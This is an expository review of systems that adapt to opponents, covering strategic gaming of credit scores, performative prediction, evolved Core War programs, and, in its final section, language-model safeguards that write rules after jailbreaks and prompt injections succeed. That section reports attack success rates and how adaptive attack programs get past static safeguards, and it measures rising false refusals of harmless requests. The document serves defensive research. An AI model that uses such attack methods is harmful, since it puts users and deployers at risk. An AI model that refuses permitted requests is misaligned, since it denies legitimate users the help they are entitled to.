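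Suppose that only borrowers with a true credit score of 60 or more repay their loans. A loan is worth $20 to each applicant, and applicants can raise their reported scores for $1 a point. If the lender sets the cutoff at 60, anyone with a true score of 40 or more can get a loan. If it sets the cutoff at 80, applicants with true scores below 60 would have to spend more than the loan is worth. Loans then go only to people who will repay, although many of them have inflated their scores to qualify.

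The stricter cutoff burdens people who would have repaid anyway. An applicant with a true score of 65 must now spend $15 inflating his score to get a loan he already deserved. An applicant with the same true score who has to spend $2 a point will add at most 10 points, so the lender rejects him. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) warns that most systems of this kind risk disadvantaging groups for whom effort is more costly. A lender that looks only at its default rate would see no problem, because the $15 does not appear in its accounts.

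Finding a good cutoff is easy when there is one score and each point is equally hard for everyone to gain. Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods for a broader class of cost functions, with errors arbitrarily close to the theoretical minimum. The general problem is computationally hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that no algorithm can always find even a local optimum, a classifier that no small change would improve, in reasonable (polynomial) time unless P and PLS, two classes of problems thought to differ, are the same. This result concerns the hardest cases and does not prevent a lender from solving a small problem like the one in Kenya.

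### Gaming and real improvement

In the examples so far, people game their scores, which means they change the scores without changing what the scores are supposed to measure. Sending fewer texts, for instance, does not raise anyone's income. In improvement, the effort that raises the score also changes the quality being measured, as when a student studies for an exam and learns the subject. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) notes that early work on strategic classification mostly considered gaming, and that Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019) examined people who could improve.

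The same change in a feature can reflect gaming or a real improvement. Björkegren and colleagues cite a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which one of the five most common reasons for saving money in digital accounts was to qualify for a larger loan. A borrower who withdraws the savings as soon as he gets the loan has gamed the score. If he keeps them, he has become a better risk, because they may help him repay when he loses a week's wages. The lender sees the same balance in both cases when it makes the loan, and can tell them apart only from later repayments.

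A lender could use only features that directly affect repayment, so that raising the score would also help the borrower repay. But the lender would lose the information in features that only correlate with repayment, some of which may be hard to fake. The robust rule keeps these features and reduces their weights according to how easily people can change them.

### When a rule changes its own training data

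If a lender retrains its rule after borrowers have responded, the new data reflect the old rule. This is a case of performative prediction, in which a rule influences what it predicts.

Perdomo and colleagues worked out when repeated retraining settles down. Their condition uses three quantities:

- ε, the sensitivity, is the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the rule. The shift is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that cases must move to turn one distribution into the other.
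- β, the smoothness, limits how much the slope of the loss (the penalty for errors) can change per unit of change in the data or the rule.
- γ, the strong convexity, is the minimum curvature of the loss, or how quickly its slope must increase as the rule moves away from the best one.

Suppose the lender changes its rule by an amount d. The data shift by at most εd, which changes the slope of the loss by at most βεd. Because the slope increases by at least γ per unit, the best rule for the new data is at most (βε/γ)d away from the best rule for the old data. If

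ε < γ/β

then each change is smaller than the last, and retraining converges to a single rule.

In the simplest case, the rule is one number θ, the loss is squared error, and the outcome it predicts is 1 + εθ. The outcome rises with the prediction, as with the bank whose higher interest charges made defaults more likely. Retraining replaces the old prediction with the outcome it produced:

new θ = 1 + ε × old θ

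For squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition is ε < 1. Starting from 0 with ε = 0.5, the rule goes to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and approaches 2. With ε = 1.2, it goes to 1, 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and grows without limit.

A response can also work against the prediction, as when fraudsters abandon whatever a filter penalizes. If the outcome is 1 − εθ and ε = 0.5, retraining moves the rule θ to 1, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.625, and it settles at about 0.67. With ε = 1.2, the response is too strong and retraining again fails, moving the rule to 1, −0.2, 1.24 and −0.49 in ever larger swings.

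Perdomo and colleagues also simulated borrowers' responses using real credit records. Changing features had the same kind of cost as in the Kenyan experiment, with ε equal to 1/c, so the data were more sensitive to the rule when features were easier to change. Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and failed when it was large. A version that adjusted the rule in small steps also settled when ε was small. None of the values they tried met that version's condition, so retraining can work even when the condition isn't met.

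### Retraining compared with anticipating the response

Björkegren and colleagues compared retraining with their robust rule in a simulation of three behaviors, one of which was highly predictive and easy to fake. Each retraining used the data from all earlier rounds.

| Rule | Squared error after people respond |
|---|---|
| Standard, never retrained | 3,961 |
| Retrained once | 626 |
| Retrained twice | 8.4 |
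| Retrained three times | 4.4 |
| Retrained 100 times | 2.11 |
| Retrained 1,000 times | 1.96 |
| Robust | 1.94 |

When retraining used only the latest round, the rule kept alternating between high and low weights on the easily faked behavior, much as the spam filter alternated between two states when the sender kept adapting. Keeping data from earlier rounds prevented this, but a lender might not survive the first two rounds.

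The researchers chose the simulation to show how standard methods can fail, so such large errors may be unusual. The robust rule does badly if people do not respond, with an error of 9.2 compared with 0.27 for the standard rule. It also depends on good estimates of c. When costs were estimated at twice their true value and links between behaviors were ignored, its error rose to 10.8, higher than the standard rule's error after two retrainings. But retraining this rule twice reduced its error to 2.5, so even rough estimates gave the lender a much safer starting point.

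### Why a stable rule can be a poor one

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish stable rules from optimal ones. A rule is stable if, on the data it produces, no other rule has a lower loss, so retraining on those data returns the same rule. A rule is optimal if it has the lowest loss when each rule is judged on the data that it would itself produce.

Suppose a lender predicts what share of a group of borrowers will repay. If it predicts less than 70%, it charges high interest and 50% repay. If it predicts 70% or more, it charges low interest and 90% repay. Predictions of 50% and 90% are both stable because each matches the repayment rate it produces, but the average squared error per borrower is 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 at 90%. A lender that starts at 50% will never discover the better prediction by retraining, because 50% of borrowers repay in every new batch of data.

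This can happen because the response jumps at 70%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that when the response is gradual and weak, every stable rule lies close to every optimal one, though the two can still differ. In one of their examples, a prediction slightly shifts the odds of a coin flip. Suppose a coin would land heads 70% of the time at a neutral prediction of 50%, and each extra percentage point in the prediction adds 0.2 points to the actual chance. The stable prediction is then 75%, which is also the true chance. If a second coin behaves the same way with tails, the optimal prediction for the first coin is about 83%, although it then lands heads only 77% of the time. Exaggerating makes the coins more predictable, which lowers the average squared error from 0.188 to 0.183. An optimal rule can therefore be inaccurate about individuals, and neither stability nor optimality measures whether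 borrowers are better off.

The optimal rule is usually harder to find than a stable one, and *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) notes that methods for finding it need much stricter conditions. The lender would have to know how people would respond to rules it has never used, which is why Björkegren and colleagues measured the costs of changing each behavior before choosing a rule.

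A lender may also draw the wrong conclusions from its existing customers. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies cases in which a prediction affects the training sample, the wider population, or both. In the worst case, the sample behaves as predicted and the population does the opposite, so the rule looks accurate until the lender applies it to new customers. The paper's bounds on this error show a trade-off between changing the world with predictions and learning from it. Retraining on samples already distorted by the predictions can improve these bounds.

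The theorems of Perdomo and colleagues and of Lee and Zrnic assume that the same rule always produces the same data, but people can find new ways to game an old rule. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) therefore lets the cost of gaming depend on past decisions. In its model, a designer who accounts for this curbs gaming better over time.

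Such a designer would need fresh estimates of the costs, but repeating the Kenyan experiment every year would be expensive. Björkegren and colleagues tried a cheaper method. They asked 177 people, including researchers and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the rewards. The costs implied by these predictions had a correlation of 0.75 with the experimental estimates, although the respondents thought the behaviors were easier to change than they were.

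## Programs evolved against each other in Core War

Core War is a game in which small programs try to crash each other in a shared computer memory. Researchers can save every program and replay any fight, so they can follow both sides as they adapt. The studies of spam filters and malware detectors had no such record, because few of their adversaries had faced the exact rule under test. The most detailed experiment of this kind, Digital Red Queen, appeared in January 2026 and builds on work with evolving opponents dating back to 1990.

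### How Core War works

D. G. Jones and A. K. Dewdney introduced Core War in 1984. Players write programs, called warriors, in a simple language called Redcode. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which the memory is a ring of 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction. Warriors of at most 100 instructions start at random places in the ring, and the simulator executes one instruction from each in turn. A warrior can run several processes at once, and any process that reaches an instruction called DAT stops. A warrior loses when all its processes have stopped. According to *CodeClash* (2025), a programming benchmark that includes Core War, a fight is a draw if no warrior has lost after a set number of steps. *Digital Red Queen* sets this limit at 80,000.

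The memory does not separate code from data, so a warrior can overwrite its opponent's instructions. A "bomber" that writes a DAT into every fourth cell outside its own code, taking three turns per write, gets through the whole memory in about 6,000 turns and hits every stationary warrior at least four instructions long. A "replicator" can survive this by copying itself to new places, and a "scanner" searches for enemy code before it attacks.

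Only the warriors change in Core War, so if a champion starts losing, the cause must be its new opponents rather than background drift. The simulator also reports each result immediately, so labels are never late or missing.

### Evolving opponents before Core War

Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, evolved sorting networks, which sort a list of numbers through a fixed sequence of comparisons, swapping each pair that is in the wrong order. Three comparisons are enough to sort three numbers: first and second, second and third, then first and second again. Without the third comparison, the network still sorts four of the six possible orders and fails only when the smallest number comes last. It would score 67% on random lists, but zero against a tester who always put the smallest number last.

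Hillis evolved networks to sort lists of sixteen numbers. The networks soon sorted most lists, so most tests no longer distinguished good networks from slightly better ones. He therefore let the test lists evolve too, as "parasites" that did well when networks failed on them. If many networks shared a fault, lists that exposed it spread. This kept the networks from getting stuck at an imperfect design that no small change would improve.

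However, progress is hard to measure when opponents also change. If each side wins half its fights for a hundred generations, both may have improved greatly, or both may be cycling through the same strategies. In 1995 Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed testing the best individual of each generation against the best opponents from all earlier generations, a form of time-shift test. If an individual beats recent opponents but loses to much older ones, its population has lost an old skill.

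Simione and Nolfi (2019) distinguish three kinds of progress: local progress against current opponents, historical progress against past ones, and global progress against new ones. Cliff and Miller's contests can reveal the first two, but detecting global progress requires opponents from outside the experiment. According to Simione and Nolfi, earlier experiments had shown no long-term global progress. The most common outcome was a cycle in which populations abandoned and rediscovered similar strategies.

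In 1997, Rosin and Belew proposed ways to reduce this cycling. Donaghy and Rastogi (2026), in *DEI*, credit them with the "hall of fame", an archive of past champions that new individuals must also face. Rosin and Belew also used competitive fitness sharing, which gives a larger reward for beating an opponent that few others can beat. This protects an individual with a rare skill even if its overall record is mediocre.

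### How forgetting causes cycling

An archive might help when warriors beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose replicators win 80% of their fights against bombers, bombers win 80% against scanners, and scanners win 80% against replicators. When two warriors of the same kind fight, each wins half the time. A hybrid of all three wins 62% against each of the other kinds. The first champion is a bomber, and in each round the new champion is the kind with the highest average win rate against the opponents in the archive.

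| Opponents in the archive | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest champion | Replicator | Scanner | Bomber | Replicator | Scanner | Bomber |
| Latest two champions | Replicator | Replicator | Scanner | Scanner | Bomber | Bomber |
| All champions | Replicator | Replicator | Hybrid | Hybrid | Hybrid | Hybrid |

With an archive of one, each champion beats the previous one 80% of the time, so every round looks like a success, but the bomber returns in round 3 because no scanner had to guard against bombers. An archive of two only slows the cycle. With the full archive, the opponents in round 3 are one bomber and two replicators. Scanners and replicators both average 60% against them, so the hybrid is selected with an average of 62%. The shorter archives never select the hybrid because it is never the best program against any single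 specialist.

The full archive stops the cycle only because a hybrid exists. If there were just three kinds of warrior, a longer archive would lengthen each phase of the cycle but would not end the cycle.

### Digital Red Queen step by step

Digital Red Queen begins with one warrior and adds a new champion each round. Within a round, it repeats the following steps many times:

1. It picks a warrior at random from a grid. The grid's two axes are the number of processes a warrior starts and the amount of memory it uses, and each square holds the best warrior found so far with that behavior.
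2. It gives the code to a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, and asks for a change that could improve it. The model can also write a new warrior from scratch.
3. It runs the new warrior in the same memory as the earlier champions and averages the score over 20 fights with different starting positions.
4. It puts the new warrior in the square that matches its behavior if the square is empty or the new warrior scored higher than the one there.

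The highest-scoring warrior in the grid becomes the champion and joins the opponents for the next round. The search method, called MAP-Elites, keeps weak but unusual warriors because a later change may make one of them strong. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the grid with a single square, the search did significantly worse, especially in later rounds.

The score rewards both surviving and eliminating others. In a fight with N warriors and T steps, those still running share N/T points at each step:

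score(i) = Σ (N/T) × Aᵢ(t) / Σⱼ Aⱼ(t), summed over steps t from 1 to T

where A(t) is 1 if a warrior is still running at step t and 0 if not. If one of two warriors crashes the other a quarter of the way through, the winner gets 0.25 points for the first quarter and 1.5 for the rest, or 1.75 in total, while the loser gets 0.25. If both survive, each gets 1. In a fight with many warriors, a high score doesn't require beating each opponent individually, because a warrior can also gain by surviving while the others destroy each other.

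The language model's weights never change, and it does not receive the results of the fights. All the adaptation is in the warriors' saved text, so the warriors are closer to stored rules than to a retrained classifier.

### Specialists and generalists

Kumar and colleagues first tried a single round against a fixed opponent, running a separate 1,000-step search against each of 294 warriors written by people. The table compares the results with warriors that the language model wrote without evolution.

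| Warriors | Human-written warriors beaten | Beaten or tied |
|---|---|---|
| One unevolved warrior, on average | 1.7% | – |
| Best of eight unevolved attempts, together | 22.1% | – |
| All the evolved warriors, together | 89.1% | 96.3% |
| One evolved warrior, on average | – | 27.9% |

The 96.3% figure counts every human-written warrior that at least one evolved warrior beat or tied. To achieve that in a real contest, a player would have to know each opponent in advance and pick the right specialist. A player who had to choose a single warrior beforehand would average 27.9%.

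The specialists also overlap a great deal. If each warrior beat or tied a random 27.9% of opponents, ten warriors would be enough to beat or tie 1 − 0.721¹⁰, or about 96%, of them. In the experiment, it took up to 294 warriors to reach the same coverage, so many of them probably beat or tied the same easy opponents. A large collection of specialized rules can similarly offer less protection than its size suggests.

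### What changed over many rounds

The second experiment started separate runs of many rounds from 96 human-written warriors. Kumar and colleagues varied the archive, so that new warriors faced only the latest champion in some runs and up to ten past champions in others. They then tested the champions one-on-one against 317 human-written warriors, and called the share that a champion beat or tied its generality.

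Average generality rose over the rounds, so the champions improved against opponents that the search had not trained them to beat. This is evidence of global progress in Simione and Nolfi's sense, at least against this set of opponents. Kumar and colleagues highlight one of the best champions, which beat 80% of the human-written warriors and beat or tied 85%. Another champion combined replication with bombing, much like the hybrid in the earlier example.

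Lengthening the archive from one champion to ten led to 77% fewer three-way cycles, in which champion A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Some cycles can arise by chance in close fights, but chance alone does not explain the drop. If every result were a coin toss, a quarter of all triplets would form a cycle.

Generality rose even with an archive of one, so cycling did not prevent all progress. One reason may be that every round's grid started with all the earlier champions, whatever the length of the archive, so the search could still build on their code after it had stopped testing warriors against them.

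The champions of separate runs also became more alike in behavior, but not in code. Kumar and colleagues recorded each champion's scores against all the human-written warriors, and these scores varied less from run to run as the rounds went on. They compared the code using embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes from a text so that similar texts get similar numbers. The embeddings varied about as much at the end as at the beginning.

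Kumar and colleagues compare this to convergent evolution, in which insects and mammals evolved eyes independently. The effect was weak and appeared only when they combined many runs. The rise in generality may explain some of it, because warriors that beat nearly everyone necessarily have similar results. A poor measure alone does not explain the lack of convergence in the code, since the same embeddings predicted 44% of the variation in generality.

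Warriors that ran many processes did best on average. An opponent has to stop all of them to win, so a single hit does little damage.

### More varied opponents

Donaghy and Rastogi extended Digital Red Queen to four language models that shared their champions after each round. They compared this setup with four copies of one model sharing champions and with one model working alone. The total number of requests to the models was about equal in each case. The table shows the average peak generality, measured on a fixed set of human-written warriors.

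| Model | Alone | Four copies | Four different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.5% | 82.5% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 75.0% | 72.5% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 70.0% | 76.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65.0% | 53.8% | 70.0% |

All four did best in the mixed group, though some of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Shared champions served both as opponents and as starting points for new warriors, so the improvement could come from tougher opposition, new ideas, or both.

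An archive also appears to help outside Core War. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Evaluation*, used language models to rewrite programs that play a simulated game of capture the flag between teams of three. Their method, FAMOU, adds each new champion to the opponents used in training. With one of the two language models they tried, FAMOU's programs won 74% of games against training opponents and 62% against new ones. Programs from a rival method with fixed opponents won 78% against training opponents and 34% against new ones.

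The archive may not explain the whole difference, because FAMOU also scored its best candidates over 20 games per opponent instead of three. In preliminary tests, scores from three games had almost no correlation with scores from longer series. Tests that noisy would limit the value of an archive, because they can't reliably show which program is better. When Li and colleagues removed one feature at a time, a combined measure of wins and scoring margin fell from 0.521 to 0.450 without the archive and to 0.385 without the longer series. They ran each of these versions only once, and the drop without the archive was not statistically significant.

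### Opponents that never answer back

In Digital Red Queen, each new warrior adapts to earlier champions that never change, which falls short of Red Queen dynamics. A live opponent could study the new champion for weaknesses, as a spammer does with a new filter. Sakana AI's *Digital Red Queen*, a web article about the research, lists simultaneous co-evolution as a subject for future work.

The human-written test warriors are fixed too, so they show whether a champion can handle a variety of existing tactics, but not how long it would keep winning once players had read its code. A fixed test can also become too easy. Reynolds (2023), in *Coevolution of Camouflage*, evolved camouflage patterns against simulated predators that learned to find them. He measured the camouflage's progress with a standard predator that never learned, and warns that the patterns could keep improving after this predator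 had failed to find them in every trial.

As the archive grows, warriors also face less pressure to adapt to new opponents. The latest champion is one of two opponents in round 2 but one of 20 in round 20, so by then a warrior can do poorly against it and still score well. Kumar and colleagues note that this partly explains why behavior changed less and less within each run. A bank would have the same problem if it trained its fraud filter equally on every fraud since it opened, because last week's new trick would hardly affect the filter.

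One remedy, used by Li and colleagues, is to double the weight of the opponent that the current champion beats least often. If ten opponents each count for 10%, the hardest one then counts for 20% and the others for about 8.9% each. The method keeps old opponents in the archive without letting wins against many of them hide a new weakness.

Core War also has no legitimate users to protect, so a warrior can attack anything it finds, whereas a fraud filter has to let legitimate payments through. If a bank tested new filters only on an archive of past attacks, it could approve one that stopped every attack by blocking half its customers. The bank would also need to test every new filter on an archive of legitimate payments.

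### When only one side learns

*Co-Evolving Complexity* (Hill, 2025) describes a game in which both sides learn at the same time. Four defenders hold one end of a board while an attacker sends units toward them. The attacker chooses each unit's lane, strength and speed, and stronger units use more of the attacker's limited energy. Both sides trained for 500 games, and Hill counted how often they used certain tactics. The attacker could send units down both edges of the board at once (flanking) or send one unit directly behind another as a shield. The defenders could spread out or gather in one lane. The table shows the share of games with each tactic, averaged over 100 runs.

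| Who learned | Flanking | Shielding | Spreading out | Gathering | Average game, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 94% | 98% | 93% | 81% | 83 |
| Attacker only | 14% | 21% | – | – | 14 |
| Defenders only | – | – | 13% | 9% | 216 |
| Neither | 10% | 7% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 19 |

Hill concludes that one side's progress stalled when the other "ceased to adapt". But in the one-sided tests, the opponent acted at random throughout, so it had never adapted at all. Against random defenders, the attacker won in 14 steps and had little reason to learn flanking. Short games also left less time for flanking, but that cannot explain why defenders rarely spread out in games of 216 steps. The results show that complex tactics develop against a competent opponent, but not that the opponent has to keep learning.

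Kumar and colleagues' experiments come closer to separating the effect of new opponents from the effect of opponents that adapt. Evolving warriors against a single competent but fixed opponent produced specialists that beat or tied only 27.9% of human-written warriors on average. In the longer runs, each opponent was also fixed, but the evolved warriors kept becoming more general as new champions joined or replaced old ones. New opponents may therefore matter more than whether any particular opponent adapts.

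Hill also suggests that cycling prevents forgetting, because the attacker can return to any tactic that the defenders have stopped guarding against. But in the rock-paper-scissors example, forgetting causes the cycle. Both can be true if old tactics return before the defenders have lost the skill to counter them, but a defender who has already lost that skill has to face the old attack again before relearning it. A researcher could test whether continued adaptation matters by training both sides, freezing the attacker halfway through, and comparing the defenders' later progress with that of defenders whose attacker kept learning.

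## Language-model safeguards that store rules from past attacks

Many companies now use language models as agents, programs that can read email, search databases and run code. Attackers try to make these agents do harm through jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past a model's safety training, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in something the agent reads. Several research groups have built safeguards that write a rule in plain language after a successful attack, without changing the model's weights. Like the warriors in Core War, these safeguards keep what they learn as text, but they must also serve legitimate users.

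### From a harmful episode to a rule

Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, describe a safeguard of this kind. Suppose a bank's email agent can look up accounts, and someone gets it to send him another customer's balance. The safeguard responds in four steps:

1. After the episode, a language model acting as a judge reads the full record, including the request, the agent's actions and the results from its tools. It marks the episode as harmful and describes what went wrong.
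2. The model then writes up to three rules from this description. Each rule has a scope, a list of signs to look for and a list of responses. One might tell the agent to withhold a balance unless the sender is the verified account holder.
3. The safeguard compares the new rule's name with the names of stored rules. If none is similar, the new rule stands alone. Otherwise the model can merge it with an existing rule or group it with related rules under a more general one. Rules about balances and home addresses could both come under a rule about personal data.
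4. When another request arrives, the safeguard picks the three rules whose text is most similar to it, with no more than two from the same group. It adds the general rule above each and puts them all in the agent's instructions.

The safeguard stores a rule only when an attack succeeds and the judge recognizes the harm, so it learns nothing from attacks that deceive the judge. Similarly, when a malware detector labels its own training data, malware that it mistakes for harmless software is never added as malware. Le and colleagues used the same underlying model for the agent and the judge, so an attack that deceives one may also deceive the other.

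The rule collections stay small. Of 1,424 episodes with a coding agent, the judge marked 96 as harmful, and the safeguard condensed these into 23 rules. It also tracks how often each rule works and rewrites any rule that has succeeded in less than 40% of its uses.

### Freezing the rules partway

To test how much continued updating helps, Le and colleagues stopped the safeguard from learning partway through a series of attacks. They used HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and X-Teaming, an attack program that revises its prompts after seeing the agent's responses. The agent ran on the language model GLM-5.2.

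| Safeguard | Behaviors on which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 23.4% |
| Rules frozen after 100 behaviors | 13.4% |
| Rules updated throughout | 9.4% |

The frozen rules provided 10 of the 14 percentage points of protection. The percentages are consistent with 320 behaviors and 75 successful attacks without protection, 43 with frozen rules and 30 with updated rules. If those counts are right, and if the two protected runs were the same up to the freeze, updating prevented successful attacks on 13 of the last 220 behaviors, or about 6%.

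The frozen collection may have done worse than the updated one because it was incomplete, rather than because its rules went stale. After 100 behaviors, it may still have lacked rules for some of the requests that came later, which would have put it at a disadvantage even against an attacker who never changed. If the rules had gone stale, the same rules would have stopped fewer attacks as time passed, and a total for the whole series cannot show whether that happened.

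The freeze test also covers only one series. In a separate comparison, X-Teaming succeeded against the same model without a safeguard on 15.6% of behaviors, compared with 23.4% in the freeze test. Le and colleagues attribute the difference to the freeze test's cumulative counting, but at 7.8 points it is nearly twice the four-point gain from updating.

That separate comparison covered three models and two attack programs, X-Teaming and AutoDAN-Turbo, which also revises its prompts. The table shows how often attacks succeeded with no safeguard, with the best of four existing safeguards that do not learn from attacks during use, and with Self-Evolving Defense.

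| Model | Attack | No safeguard | Best static safeguard | Self-Evolving Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 79.7% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | X-Teaming | 50.0% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3% | 23.1% | 7.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | X-Teaming | 15.6% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| Kimi K3 | X-Teaming | 28.1% | 13.9% | 10.5% |

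The advantage over the best static safeguard is 62 points in the first row but less than four in three other rows. Stored rules helped most on the model that was easiest to attack. The safeguards also differ in ways other than whether they update, so continued learning may explain only part of the advantage.

A company that tests a static safeguard only on a fixed list of requests can greatly overestimate its protection. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, reduced the success rate of plain harmful requests to DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 25.9% to 2.8%. But it made almost no difference against AutoDAN-Turbo, an adaptive attack that still succeeded 97.9% of the time.

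Success rates also depend on how long the attacker keeps trying. In a series of 100 behaviors without a safeguard, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 98, with a median of three attempts. Against Self-Evolving Defense, it succeeded on 10, with a median of 11.5 attempts. Some of those successes came at the start, before the safeguard had any rules. Later successes were rare, but an attacker with more time might have had more.

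### Learning an unfamiliar attack

*MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes Membrane, a safeguard that stores rules in pairs. Each entry gives the conditions for refusing a harmful request and for allowing a harmless one that looks similar. For the bank's agent, an entry might refuse an unverified request for a balance but allow a question about how to check one's own balance. A small language model reads each request together with the relevant entries and decides whether to allow it.

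Choi and colleagues combine two kinds of error into a score they call F1. It differs from the F1 used for spam and malware, which combines precision and recall. Let ASR be the attack success rate and FRR the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the safeguard refuses. Then

F1 = 2(1 − ASR)(1 − FRR) / [(1 − ASR) + (1 − FRR)]

F1 here is the harmonic mean of the share of attacks stopped and the share of harmless requests allowed. If 30% of attacks succeed and the safeguard refuses 10% of harmless requests, F1 is 2 × 0.7 × 0.9/1.6, or about 0.79. A safeguard that refuses either everything or nothing scores zero.

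To test updating, Choi and colleagues prepared Membrane using five attack methods, then sent it a stream that mixed harmless requests with attacks using a sixth. One copy kept its original entries, while another could revise them after each decision. They ran this test for six methods on each of two benchmarks, HarmBench and AgentHarm, which tests agents that use tools. The table shows six of the 12 streams, with the frozen copy's figure before the arrow and the updated copy's final figure after it.

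| Benchmark and unfamiliar attack | Attack success, % | False refusals, % | F1, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, PAIR | 17.2 → 16.4 | 5.0 → 5.1 | 88.5 → 88.9 |
| HarmBench, PAP | 46.6 → 27.0 | 2.5 → 5.4 | 69.0 → 82.4 |
| HarmBench, FlipAttack | 15.0 → 0.7 | 5.0 → 4.8 | 89.7 → 97.2 |
| AgentHarm, PAP | 73.9 → 34.5 | 5.1 → 17.0 | 41.0 → 73.2 |
| AgentHarm, ReNeLLM | 31.2 → 1.8 | 7.4 → 13.0 | 78.9 → 92.3 |
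| AgentHarm, AutoDAN-Turbo | 53.4 → 39.9 | 4.5 → 9.4 | 62.6 → 72.3 |

Updating improved F1 by more than the margin of error on all 12 streams except PAIR on HarmBench. False refusals also rose on every stream except FlipAttack on HarmBench.

Choi and colleagues generated the attack prompts in advance, against a model without Membrane, and then replayed them, so the attackers in these streams never responded to the safeguard. The experiment therefore shows that Membrane can learn an unfamiliar attack that stays the same, which is easier than keeping up with an attacker who changes tactics in response.

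The frozen copies also had few examples. Choi and colleagues prepared them with 28 harmful requests for HarmBench and 8 for AgentHarm, each paired with a harmless one, while the updated copies then processed hundreds more requests. In another experiment on HarmBench, preparing Membrane with 80 pairs raised F1 by 32.6 points, and the first seven pairs accounted for about 20 of those points. Much of the benefit of updating may therefore come from completing a small collection, as in the freeze test by Le and colleagues.

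Membrane's entries apply beyond the attacks that produced them. When Choi and colleagues prepared it with attacks from a single method and tested it on the other methods, it kept 87% of its F1 on HarmBench and 88% on AgentHarm. An attacker who switches from one known method to another would therefore gain less than the fraudsters who switched from "refund" to "reimbursement".

### Literal and general rules

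A rule that quotes the wording of an old attack has the same weakness as the bank's word filter, while a rule about the attacker's goal is harder to escape by rewording. Le and colleagues measured what this generality adds by building up their safeguard one part at a time on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They used the two adaptive attack programs and RedCode, a fixed set of tests in which a coding agent may run risky code.

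| What the safeguard stores | AutoDAN-Turbo | X-Teaming | RedCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.0% | 50.0% | 95.6% |
| Records of past attacks | 42.3% | 19.7% | 25.6% |
| Rules written from those records | 28.1% | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| Rules grouped under general ones | 17.8% | 7.8% | 11.3% |

Showing the agent records of similar past attacks produced more than two thirds of the total reduction in attack success. Turning the records into rules and then grouping the rules cut the remaining attack success by more than half. Grouping reduced the success of the adaptive attacks by 37% and 44%, but reduced success on the fixed tests by only 18%. We would expect this if general rules help most when attackers can change their wording.

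Hu and Hooi (2026), in *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, also write general rules that describe an attack's method but not its harmful subject. They started with no rules and sent attacks in batches of 20 to a safeguard running on a Gemini model. After the first batch, attack success fell to nearly zero for all four methods they tried. However, each series of batches contained only one method, so a single good rule could stop the remaining attacks. Hu and Hooi report that the safeguard also held up against an attack that combined methods to avoid triggering the rules.

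Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of rule directly in *Beyond Handcrafted Security*. Their system, HARD, can learn general policies, which are principles in the agent's instructions, and literal "gates", which block tool calls that match particular patterns before they run. A language model reads each failure and chooses the kind of rule that seems better suited to prevent it. The table shows the success rate of direct attacks after HARD had learned from a separate set of training failures.

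| Rules learned | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks, one request | Adaptive attacks, several requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 36.1% | 30.9% |
| Gates only | 53.0% | 32.5% | 26.5% |
| Policies only | 16.9% | 27.7% | 4.8% |
| Both | 12.1% | 26.5% | 12.1% |

In the last column, policies alone let through 4.8% of attacks, and policies learned alongside gates let through 12.1%. Ruan and colleagues suggest that gates catch an attack's surface patterns, so the policies are under less pressure to generalize. The policies also don't learn from the failures that go to the gates.

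The evidence that gates do harm is weak. The test set had 83 tasks, so the difference is about 10 successful attacks against 4, which could be due to chance. In the other adaptive test, learning both kinds did slightly better, with about 22 successful attacks against 23. The evidence is stronger that gates achieve little on their own, since they barely reduced successful adaptive attacks in either test.

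Liang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAITLYN*, found a similar weakness in literal rules. Their safeguard first checks text against scripted patterns, then passes anything the patterns don't flag to a language model with more general instructions. Across four collections of attacks, the patterns alone caught between 3.2% and 48.4% of attacks, while the language model alone caught between 73.1% and 96.8%.

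The patterns raised no false alarms, cost nothing to run and took about a hundredth of a second per text, whereas the language model flagged 6.0% of harmless texts and took more than eight seconds per text. Literal rules therefore make a fast, cheap first filter. To stop attackers who reword their attacks, a safeguard also needs general rules, which are more likely to block legitimate users.

### The cost to legitimate users

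On Membrane's hardest stream, the AgentHarm tests with PAP, updating improved F1 but can be a poor trade-off when attacks are rare. It lowered attack success from 73.9% to 34.5% and raised false refusals from 5.1% to 17.0%. F1 gives these two rates equal importance however rare attacks are. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 requests to the bank's agent are attacks. At these rates, updating would stop 39 more attacks and refuse about 1,180 more harmless requests, or 30 for each attack stopped. The real number of extra refusals would probably be lower, because the harmless requests in the test were designed to resemble attacks and most customers' requests do not.

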